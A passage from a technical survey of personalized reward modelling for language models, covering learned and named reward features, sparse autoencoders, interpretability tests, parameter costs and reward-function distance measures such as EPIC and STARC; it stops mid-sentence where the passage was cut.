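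In its simplest form, varimax picks the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers, which favours entries that are either large or close to zero. Ana's and Carl's weights each give 2⁴ + 1⁴ = 17 on the original axes and 20.5 on the mixed ones, so with only these two people the method would choose the mixed axes. Adding one person who cares only about brevity, with weights (2, 0), reverses the choice, because that person contributes 16 on the original axes and 8 on the mixed ones. People with a single strong preference therefore help the method recover the original axes.

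Lachapelle and colleagues prove a related result for features that a neural network learns. If each task depends on only a few features, and each task's fitted weights have no more nonzero entries than the true ones, the network must recover the true features up to order and scale. Here each person would be a task. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary too much to come from a finite list. The simulated users of Barreto and colleagues would meet neither the sparsity nor the variety condition, since each one likes or dislikes all 13 properties with equal strength. We would need data to tell whether real tastes are sparse enough, and tastes that follow independent bell curves would leave the axes undetermined.

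Penalties that encourage sparsity can make learned scores easier to interpret. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models that average several linear scores, with weights that depend on the prompt instead of the person. They trained these models on questions from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without area labels. With ordinary training, the weights were nearly equal for every prompt. They then added penalties that concentrated the weight on a few scores for each prompt, spread it over all the scores across the full set of prompts, and discouraged the scores from duplicating one another. Together, the scores then covered all four areas. Of the 50 prompts that gave a score the most weight, 85% on average came from a single area, compared with 61% before. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

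Requiring non-negative weights, as LoRe does, also rules out many remixings, but not always the unwanted ones. With only Ana and Carl, the constraint would allow the mixed axes, where all their weights are positive, and reject the original axes, where Carl has a negative weight. Adding Mia, who cares only about warmth, would rule out the mixed axes because her weights on them are (0.71, −0.71).

Finally, developers can anchor some features to quantities they already know how to measure, such as length. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports using chosen features in general, since its analysis shows that a smaller set makes the reward easier to identify, and each recovered weight belongs to a specific feature. Mixing anchored and learned features brings back part of the ambiguity. Suppose brevity is anchored and the learned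 feature is warmth plus brevity. Ana's reward, 2 × brevity + warmth, becomes 1 × brevity + 1 × (warmth + brevity). The anchored feature keeps its meaning, but her weight on it halves. To prevent this, developers would also have to keep brevity out of the learned features.

### Naming the features after training

Learned features don't come with names. To name one, researchers usually collect the responses that score highest and lowest on it and ask a language model what distinguishes the two groups. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for PReF with the data from their 84 simulated users. They first rotated the features to their principal components, then had GPT-4 name each component. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits the team had used to create the users.

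That is encouraging, because the model was trained only on choices. But the case was favourable. The team had generated the responses to display seven known pairs of traits, so a few clean contrasts accounted for much of the difference between them. GPT-4 was also prompted as if one property explained each ordering, and a language model can usually find some contrast between two lists of texts.

Luo and colleagues instead identified the components of their decomposed reward models by checking which one best predicted each category of a benchmark. With the Gemma-2B reward model, component 9 was the best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, while component 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. These matches do not establish what a component measures. A component that predicts humour and user-friendliness might measure informality, for example. The team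 did not examine the components individually because the models had 2,048 or 4,096 of them.

Lee and colleagues named their eight features by starting from users instead of responses. For each feature, they took ten comparisons from the five users closest to it and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what drove the choices. The names include "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled". Each joins two qualities, which could mean that the feature mixes them or that the five users happened to share both.

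### Testing the names

A name based on a feature's extreme examples is a hypothesis that can be tested on responses not used to choose the name. Someone who knows only the name rates how well each new response fits it. If the name is accurate, the ratings should track the feature's values.

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a model with 20 component scores, trained on a large collection of real preference data. One language model described the prompts that gave each score the most weight, and another judged whether 200 new examples fitted the description. The average correlation between these judgements and the actual weights was 0.38 with the sparsity penalties and 0.29 without them. Two methods based on sparse autoencoders scored 0.09 and 0.21. Even at 0.38, the descriptions accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the weights, which is low even allowing for the fact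 that yes-or-no judgements cannot track a graded quantity perfectly. The best of the listed descriptions, covering requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help, reached 0.62. All the listed descriptions identify the kind of prompt a score handles, such as competition mathematics, but not what the score rewards in a response.

Correlation can mislead when qualities occur together, so a stronger test is to change only one of them. The paired rewrites of He and colleagues would also work for a single feature. Making a response warmer should raise the feature named warmth and leave the others roughly unchanged. Wang and colleagues changed the weights instead. They matched each of 40 attributes, such as clarity or creativity, to the component most associated with it, then gave that component all the weight. This corrected more than 60% of the comparisons that the model got wrong without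 the component. Randomly chosen components also changed many predictions, so the match between attribute and component explains only part of the effect.

The feature names should also help people predict the reward. To test this directly, researchers could show participants one person's weights with the features named, along with two new responses, and ask which response the model scores higher. They could then compare the participants' accuracy with that of people who saw no names. The test should not rely on whether people like the explanation.

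Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and as many on films, with each participant making 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw what the model would infer from it about three named features and could correct the inferences. On the dilemmas, letting people accept or remove inferences raised the model's accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points. On films, the same procedure changed accuracy by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections. They may simply have liked seeing their own edits. When participants could instead rate each feature on a five-level scale, accuracy on films rose by 2.6 points, so people's corrections can be informative.

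### Whether the opacity has only moved

A sceptic can accept that the split is exact and still say that it explains very little. Ana's weight of 1 on warmth is easy to read, but a network with billions of parameters determines what counts as warm. Each feature is in effect a neural reward model that outputs one number, and is just as hard to explain, although Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make each feature's contribution easier to interpret. For a single user, the weighted sum is harder to explain than one reward model, because there are d such outputs to explain instead of one.

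But everyone shares φ, so with six features developers need to investigate only six outputs, whereas separate neural reward models for a million people would need a million investigations. Developers can then read each person's preferences from six weights. They can also examine a shared feature far more thoroughly than anyone would examine one person's reward model, using many rewrites and human judges. This is a good reason to keep d small, since examining thousands of components even once is a large job.

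Naming the features once for all users saves work only if the names are right, because a mistake in a shared feature affects everyone. If the feature named warmth also rises with flattery, then every profile with a positive weight on warmth also rewards flattery, which the user may not want. Developers also have to test the names again for each new version of φ, because retraining can recombine the features.

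## Building the feature set from concepts people can read

When features are named only after training, one feature can mix several qualities. The alternative is to start from concepts that people can read and learn only how much each one matters. The concepts can come from attributes that annotators score, from a sparse autoencoder, or from a language model asked to list what people might care about. This limits how much training can shape the features, which can make predictions worse.

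### Attributes that annotators score

The most direct method is to choose the attributes first and collect ratings for each one. The best-known early example is ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) released in May 2024. Its training data rated responses on 19 attributes, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. For each attribute i, ArmoRM computes a score that is linear in the final internal values h of a language model:

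sᵢ(x, y) = aᵢ · h(x, y)

This takes very little training. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) froze an existing reward model built on Llama-3 8B and saved its internal values for the rated responses. An ordinary linear regression, run on a CPU, then found the weights aᵢ.

A second, much smaller network takes the prompt and outputs a weight gᵢ for each attribute. The reward is the weighted sum:

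r(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) sᵢ(x, y)

The weights depend on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a limerick. In the reward-feature model, the weights depend on the person instead.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the top score on the leaderboard at the time. It beat both GPT-4 as a judge and a conventional Bradley–Terry model built on Llama-3 8B, so a reward model can use named attributes and still score well. But ArmoRM was also trained on ratings, which contain information that comparisons lack, so the result doesn't show how the readable form itself affected the score. Extending the method also takes a lot of work because every new attribute needs new ratings, and it can only include attributes that somebody thought of.

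### A large dictionary with few active entries

A sparse autoencoder finds features without any ratings. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the internal values h of a language model into a longer list of M numbers, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = TopK(E(h − b)), ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offset b to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², without using any data on people's preferences. Some versions have no fixed K and instead penalise the sum of the entries of z.

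Each column of D is a direction in the space of internal values, and the autoencoder approximates each response as a combination of a few of these directions. It replaces a short list of dense features, which all have a value for every response, with a large dictionary in which only a few entries are active for each response. One reward model described below has 4,096 internal values and a dictionary of 65,536 entries, and each response activates 192 of those entries.

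A sparse dictionary makes features easier to name. With only six dense features, each has to cover many qualities. A dictionary can have separate entries for refusing a request, telling a joke and mentioning the environment, and each entry stays at zero for most responses. We can then name an entry by finding what the few responses that activate it have in common.

Sparsity also removes much of the rotation ambiguity. Suppose two entries are each active in 10% of responses, and never together. If we replaced them with their sum and difference, both new entries would be active in 20%. The limit on active entries therefore favours the original two.

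The disadvantage of a larger dictionary is that it has more weights to estimate, as any larger set of features does. Each answer also provides no information about most of those weights. If four of 32 features are active in a typical comparison, only about five of a person's 40 answers help estimate a given weight. With 65,536 entries, most would never be active in those 40 comparisons. A large dictionary is therefore better suited to a reward that everyone shares, or to one in which only a few weights are personal.

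### The concepts in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to find out what existing preference datasets contain. Their method has three steps:

1. They embed both responses in each pair with a general-purpose text embedding model, which gives 1,536 values per response, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features of which four are active on average. A feature's sign indicates which response has more of the quality.
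2. GPT-5 looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. The team repeats this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the one whose judgements correlate best with the feature. If that correlation is not statistically significant, they drop the feature.
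3. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects people's choices when the difference in length is held constant.

A dictionary of 32 entries is much smaller than usual, and has fewer entries than the embedding has dimensions. The team found that pairs of responses differ in a fairly small number of ways. On the Community Alignment dataset, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number that were distinct and nameable from 24 to 72. But across all seven datasets, the larger dictionaries did not predict choices any better.

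On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After looking at examples, the team concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Readable feature names make this kind of problem possible to notice, though they don't remove it.

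Movva and colleagues measured how much the features miss by comparing them with a conventional reward model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table gives ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column gives the fraction of the reward model's advantage over guessing that the 32 features retain.

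| Dataset | Fine-tuned reward model | All 1,536 embedding values | 32 sparse features | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found even fewer important concepts. Across six datasets, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict.

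In the middle column, a logistic regression on the embeddings replaces the fine-tuned reward model, and average AUC falls by 0.063. It falls by another 0.031 when the 32 features replace the embeddings. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from relying on a general-purpose embedding, whose 1,536 values people can't read either, and one third from making the features few and sparse. On HH-RLHF, part of the first drop comes from ignoring the prompt, since adding interactions between prompt and response raised the embeddings' score from 0.647 to 0.674.

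The names describe the features only approximately. The average correlation between a feature and the judgements based on its description was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the significance test. When the team used principal components instead, the average correlation was 0.13 and only about five passed.

There is also some evidence that the features match people's own reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

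### Relabelling data and fitting personal weights

Readable features also help developers correct the data. One LMArena feature was active when one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters usually chose the response that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other questions did not change measurably. The correction overrides what the voters wanted, but developers can see which preference they are overriding and in which pairs.

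The team used the rater labels in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's weight varies from person to person. The weight varied most for writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, which had an average weight of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 between people. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

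The team then made this one weight personal and kept the others shared. Each person's weight started at the average and was adjusted as the model received more of that person's conversations, up to 16. Predictions for the remaining conversations improved steadily, and with 16 conversations AUC was 1.1% higher than with the shared weight. When only a few conversations were available, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in format gave larger gains.

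That is a small improvement, and the data were too sparse to fit many personal weights at once. However, because the features are named, developers can choose which weights to personalise and which to hold fixed. They can adapt the format to each user and leave the weights on politically charged features unchanged, so that the assistant does not just tell people what they already believe.

### Sparse features inside a reward model

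In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the dictionary into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal values halfway through a Llama-3 model, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder, and put a linear layer on top, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the dictionary entries. Finally, they trained the linear layer and the lower half of the language model on 80,000 ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

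The table shows overall scores on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B is a conventional reward model from the team that compiled SARM's comparisons.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM with a randomly initialised encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM, smaller version | 2.7 | 64.2 |
| SARM, smallest version | 2.0 | 62.5 |

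The largest SARM beat the conventional model with little more than half the parameters, so a readable layer need not lower the score. But more than two thirds of SARM's lead in the six-category average comes from one category, which tests questions with several equally good answers. SARM did worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). The comparison with a random encoder shows that the pretrained dictionary helps. But without a comparison to the same half-depth model with an ordinary linear layer and no dictionary, we can't tell whether the dictionary raises or lowers the score overall.

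The readability of the result is also debatable. With 192 active entries, explaining a single score can take up to 192 terms. GPT-4o named the entries from the text that activated them, and the weights have sensible signs, such as positive for "ethical considerations" and negative for "harmful actions and advice". But the examples for the ethics entry include a stock closing line offering further help, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about a bartender. Training also changes the layers below the frozen encoder, so an entry that stood for a single concept in ordinary text may no longer do so in the finished reward model.

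The weighted sum makes SARM easy to adjust. Zhang and colleagues found the entry most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed. This is expected, because an entry's weight has no effect on the score when the entry is inactive.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed SparseRM for small datasets. It uses a published sparse autoencoder and leaves the language model frozen. It selects the 128 autoencoder entries that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 that are active more often in rejected responses. For each response, it measures how far the language model's internal values point in each of the 256 corresponding directions. A small network with one hidden layer turns these measurements into a score.

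Liu and colleagues tested several inputs to that small network, using Gemma-2 9B as the language model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version scored the better response higher. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming concern safety, and TruthfulQA concerns common misconceptions.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internal values | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
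| 256 selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected entries | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

SparseRM performs almost as well as using all the internal values, but it gives up some of the readable form to do so. Every response has a value in all 256 directions, so the input is no longer sparse, and because of the hidden layer, the score does not split into one term per feature. The activations in the last row are the sparse features themselves, and using them lowers performance by about two points.

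With about 1,000 training pairs, SparseRM was also more accurate than most of the four reward models made by fine-tuning a language model. The team then used each reward model to filter training data for Gemma-2 9B and tested how often the resulting model favoured the better answer. With SparseRM, it did so 79.9% of the time on SafeRLHF (78.7% with a standard reward model), 60.4% on Red-Teaming (59.3%) and 65.2% on TruthfulQA (62.5%). SparseRM trains under 1% as many parameters, which is an advantage with so little data but might not be on a larger dataset.

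Both methods require training a new reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids this by using sparse autoencoders to suppress features related to formatting in existing reward models.

### Dimensions that a language model proposes

A sparse autoencoder finds whatever varies in the text, and the names come afterwards. Wojtowicz and colleagues reversed the order by having a language model say what people might care about and then locating those concepts in an embedding. Their pipeline has five stages:

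1. Sample 100 pairs of options, such as two films, ranging from similar to very different.
2. Ask the language model for five reasons to choose each option, which gives 1,000 reasons in total.
3. Have the model group the reasons into about 50 themes, then condense these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its two ends. For moral dilemmas, for example, one dimension runs from public to private.
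4. For each dimension, ask the model which of two options has more of it. Each option appears in about 30 such judgements, and the team discards those that change when the order of the options is reversed. A Bradley–Terry model converts the rest into a score for each option.
5. Use a penalised linear regression to find the direction in a 4,096-value embedding that best predicts these scores.

None of these stages uses human choices. Once the directions are known, the embedding of any new option gives its feature values, and the usual logistic regression fits a person's weights.

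The team checked how much of the variation between options the named dimensions capture. The last column shows how much the same number of principal components capture, which is the most any set of that size could.

| Domain | Named dimensions | Variance captured | Maximum for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 26% |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 32% |
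| Language-model responses | 15 | 6% | 43% |

Missing most of the variance would not matter if people didn't care about what was missed. The team's two pre-registered studies, described earlier, tested this on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people). About a third of the participants in each study made their 20 choices without seeing any inferences. For these participants, the team fitted one set of weights to the ten named dimensions and another to ten random directions. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

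Random directions are easy to beat, because ten of them capture on average only about 0.2% of the variance in a 4,096-value embedding. Principal components are a harder test because they capture about twice as much variance as the named dimensions, yet the named dimensions predicted better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Evidently, many of the differences between two texts don't affect which one people choose, and the language model was good at predicting which differences do.

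The comparison shows that the ten named dimensions do no worse than other sets of ten directions, but the team did not compare them with a penalised model that uses the whole embedding, or with one that starts from other people's weights. The team also didn't run a study on language-model responses, where the named dimensions capture the least and overlap the most.

The other participants could correct what the model inferred from their choices. For films, corrections improved predictions only when people rated each feature on a five-level scale. For dilemmas, the same scale added 2.3 points, less than accepting or removing inferences did. Corrections helped less as the model saw more choices.

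These gains also depend on how strongly the fit relies on the corrections. The figures above use settings that the team chose by cross-validation after the studies. With the settings used during the studies, accepting or removing inferences added 1.8 points on dilemmas, instead of 4.5, and 0.1 on films. Participants saw summaries produced with those earlier settings. On films, they preferred the edited version by about one point on a six-point scale, even though the edited model predicted their choices essentially no better. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would have concluded that the edits improved the model.

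### Looking for concepts in a finished reward model

Another option is to look for concepts in an existing reward model without changing it. Nadaf (2026) provides software for this in *reward-lens*. A conventional reward model ends in a weighted sum, so its final weights define a direction in the space of internal values. A concept such as formality also has a direction, which Nadaf finds by contrasting the internal values for texts with more of the concept and texts with less. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated.

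Nadaf measured this for the Skywork reward model and for ArmoRM:

| Concept | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

Nadaf also added multiples of each concept direction to the internal values and recorded the change in reward. For Skywork, the reward rose linearly, by 1.0 for each unit of agreement. For ArmoRM, no concept changed the reward by more than 0.008. On this evidence, single concepts explain Skywork, the conventional model, fairly well and hardly explain ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM consists of named attributes.

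Most of that contrast probably comes from how the measurements were made. ArmoRM has no single reward direction because its attribute weights change with the prompt, so Nadaf substituted the average of the 19 attribute directions, which ArmoRM may never use for any actual prompt. The two models also score on very different scales. On pairs that test helpfulness, the typical reward gap is 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. One unit of the helpfulness concept changes the reward by 13% of that gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM, so the difference nearly disappears.

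The Skywork results are also weaker than they look. A cosine of 0.34 means that the agreement direction accounts for about 12% of the squared length of the reward direction. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both align positively with the reward by almost the same amount, so the six concept directions probably share some other component, such as generally better writing. The change in reward per unit is also almost exactly proportional to the cosine for all six concepts. We would see this if the concept were added just before the final weighted sum, where the reward is guaranteed to change linearly, so the second measurement adds little to the first.

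Nadaf also split the final score exactly into contributions from the network's 64 main components, and compared each contribution with the effect of swapping in that component's activity from the other response in the pair. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The test used only three pairs of responses per model, but the results don't support treating a component's share of the score as a measure of how much the score depends on it. They are also a reason for caution about other exact splits.

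### What readable features cost

The cleanest comparison of methods holds the number of features fixed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used each of five methods to extract 32 features from the same 27,734 pairs of responses, then predicted which response GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash would prefer.

Three of the methods start from the difference between the two responses' embeddings: principal components, a sparse autoencoder with the design of Movva and colleagues, and a larger autoencoder from which a regression selects the 32 most predictive features. The other two train a neural network to predict the judge's choice from the prompt and both responses. One then takes principal components of the network's last hidden layer, and the other trains a sparse autoencoder on it. A feature counts as readable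 if a description of it, written from five examples, predicts which response in other pairs has more of the feature significantly more often than chance.

| Method | Readable features (out of 32) | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 selected | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
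| Trained network, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained network, sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In the first two rows, the sparse autoencoder gives more than four times as many readable features as principal components do, and its AUC is only 0.01 or 0.02 lower. Together with the results of Wojtowicz and colleagues, this suggests that readable features predict almost as well as the same number of other features from the same embedding.

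The large loss comes from building the features without training on the choices. Networks trained on the choices reached an AUC of more than 0.8, but at most six of their 32 features were readable, even with a sparse autoencoder. A network trained to output one score may organize its last layer mainly around that score, which would leave few separate concepts to name.

Readability doesn't account for all of that gap, because the trained networks also had the prompt and could combine embedding values in non-linear ways. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the improvement to non-linearity. Movva and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding prompt terms to their linear model raised its average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726. The gap is likely to be smaller when predicting people's choices, which are less consistent than a model's. On human choices, Movva and colleagues' fine-tuned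 reward model beat their 32 features by 0.094.

How much performance is lost by using readable features therefore depends on the data and on what those features replace. On LMArena, where many votes depend on format and refusals, 32 named features did almost as well as a fine-tuned reward model. On HH-RLHF, they lost most of the reward model's advantage. SARM avoided an overall loss by fine-tuning half a language model and keeping 65,536 features, but nobody could estimate that many weights from one person's answers. When a person has made only 20 choices, a few named features can be as good as any other small set.

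This favours splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part, as described earlier, and using readable features only for the personal part. Qualities that a general-purpose embedding captures poorly, such as correctness, still count through the shared part. Movva and colleagues' experiment with paragraphs and lists comes close to this design, but its shared part was also a weighted sum of the 32 features, so it had the same gaps.

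## Storing, comparing and reusing rewards as short vectors

When everyone shares a feature map, storing one more person's reward function takes only d numbers. Bose and colleagues count the trained parameters in LoRe and in two methods with larger networks, variational preference learning (VPL) and PAL. PAL describes each person's ideal response as a mixture of prototypes and scores a response by its distance from that ideal. All three methods start from the same 4,096 embedding values. The table shows the counts for B features (or prototypes) and N people, with B = 10 in the last two columns.

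| Method | Trained parameters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 4,096B + BN | 50,960 | 10,040,960 |
| VPL | 4,096 × 512 + 512² + 512 | 2,359,808 | 2,359,808 |
| PAL | 4,096 × 512 + 512² + 4,096B + BN | 2,410,256 | 12,400,256 |

Bose and colleagues' formulas don't support their conclusion that LoRe scales better than PAL and VPL as the number of users grows. LoRe and PAL both need ten numbers per person, so the difference in their trained parameters stays at 2,359,296 however many people there are. VPL's parameter count doesn't grow at all, because a network computes each person's profile from their comparisons. Above about 232,000 people, LoRe has more trained parameters than VPL. But a VPL profile has 512 numbers, so storing a million profiles takes 512 million numbers, compared with 10 million for LoRe.

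The table also leaves out the frozen embedding model that all three methods need. That model has billions of parameters, so a saving of 2.3 million is negligible. LoRe saves much more when developers would otherwise store a whole layer or model for each person. A personal final layer on the same embedding would take 4,096 numbers, and a personal reward model would take billions. LoRe stores ten numbers per person, which fit in 40 bytes at 32-bit precision.

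The stored weights work only with the feature map φ they were fitted with. If developers retrain φ, they have to keep the old version running, convert the weights to the new features, or refit each person's weights from their original comparisons. Refitting requires storing the comparisons too, which take up far more space than the weights.

### Comparing neural reward models through their outputs

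Researchers compare neural reward models by their outputs, because comparing parameters reveals little about whether two models reward the same things. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes many parameters but leaves every score the same. Networks with different architectures don't even have corresponding parameters.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000. The rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. This exhaustive search was possible only because the answers were so short. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion two-token answers, so any comparison of longer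 responses has to use a sample.

Rewards that predict the same choices may also produce different behaviour. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained simulated aircraft with two kinds of learned reward, neural networks and small decision trees that people can read. On two of three tasks, the trees reproduced the simulated preferences better than the networks did, but the aircraft trained with the trees flew worse.

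We also can't compare two rewards just by measuring how far apart their scores are. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its scores a lot without changing which behaviour is best. Two rewards with tiny values can have almost identical scores and still rank behaviours in opposite orders.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that ignores differences of scale and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when an agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Along a path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, and the best way to act stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward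 at every step is a special case.

EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. For a language model that gives a single response, the counterpart of shaping is a bonus that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes this bonus.

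Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If it follows the best policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A, then

loss ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. K measures how poorly the sample covers the transitions that the two best policies make. The bound holds for any environment dynamics, but it is loose. With K = 1 and a distance of 0.1, it allows a loss of 1.6 times the typical reward on each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter.

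The distance predicted performance well as long as the sample of transitions was broad enough. In a maze task, the team measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using transitions from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained an agent on each reward and measured the agent's return under the true reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

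| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The team designed Mirage to break the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The random agent rarely reached that spot and the expert avoided it, so Mirage looked excellent on both samples. Any method that compares rewards by their outputs has this weakness, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried.

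EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as jumping across the maze, where a learned network's output may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses this with DARD, a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value. For example, an action that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability is worth the same as one that always gives 1. The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) remove all three differences, so the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

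They also give upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that could result from using the second reward to choose between two policies. Measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies under the first reward, this loss is at least one fixed multiple of the distance and at most another in a given environment. EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound depends on the size of R_A, which shaping can inflate without changing that range.

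In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But a STARC distance applies to one environment's dynamics, whereas EPIC's bound extends to untested environments. STARC distances can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, at 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the opposite one.

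### Comparing weights on a shared basis

On a shared basis, two people's rewards can differ only in their weights. The simplest way to compare them is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. For Ana's (2, 1, 0) and Carl's (2, −1, 0), it is

(2 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6

This ignores how the features vary. To see how similarly Ana and Carl judge actual responses, let z be the feature difference between two responses. Ana's reward gap is w_A·z and Carl's is w_C·z. The order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, so we can take the average z to be zero. If Σ is the covariance matrix of z, the covariance of the two gaps is

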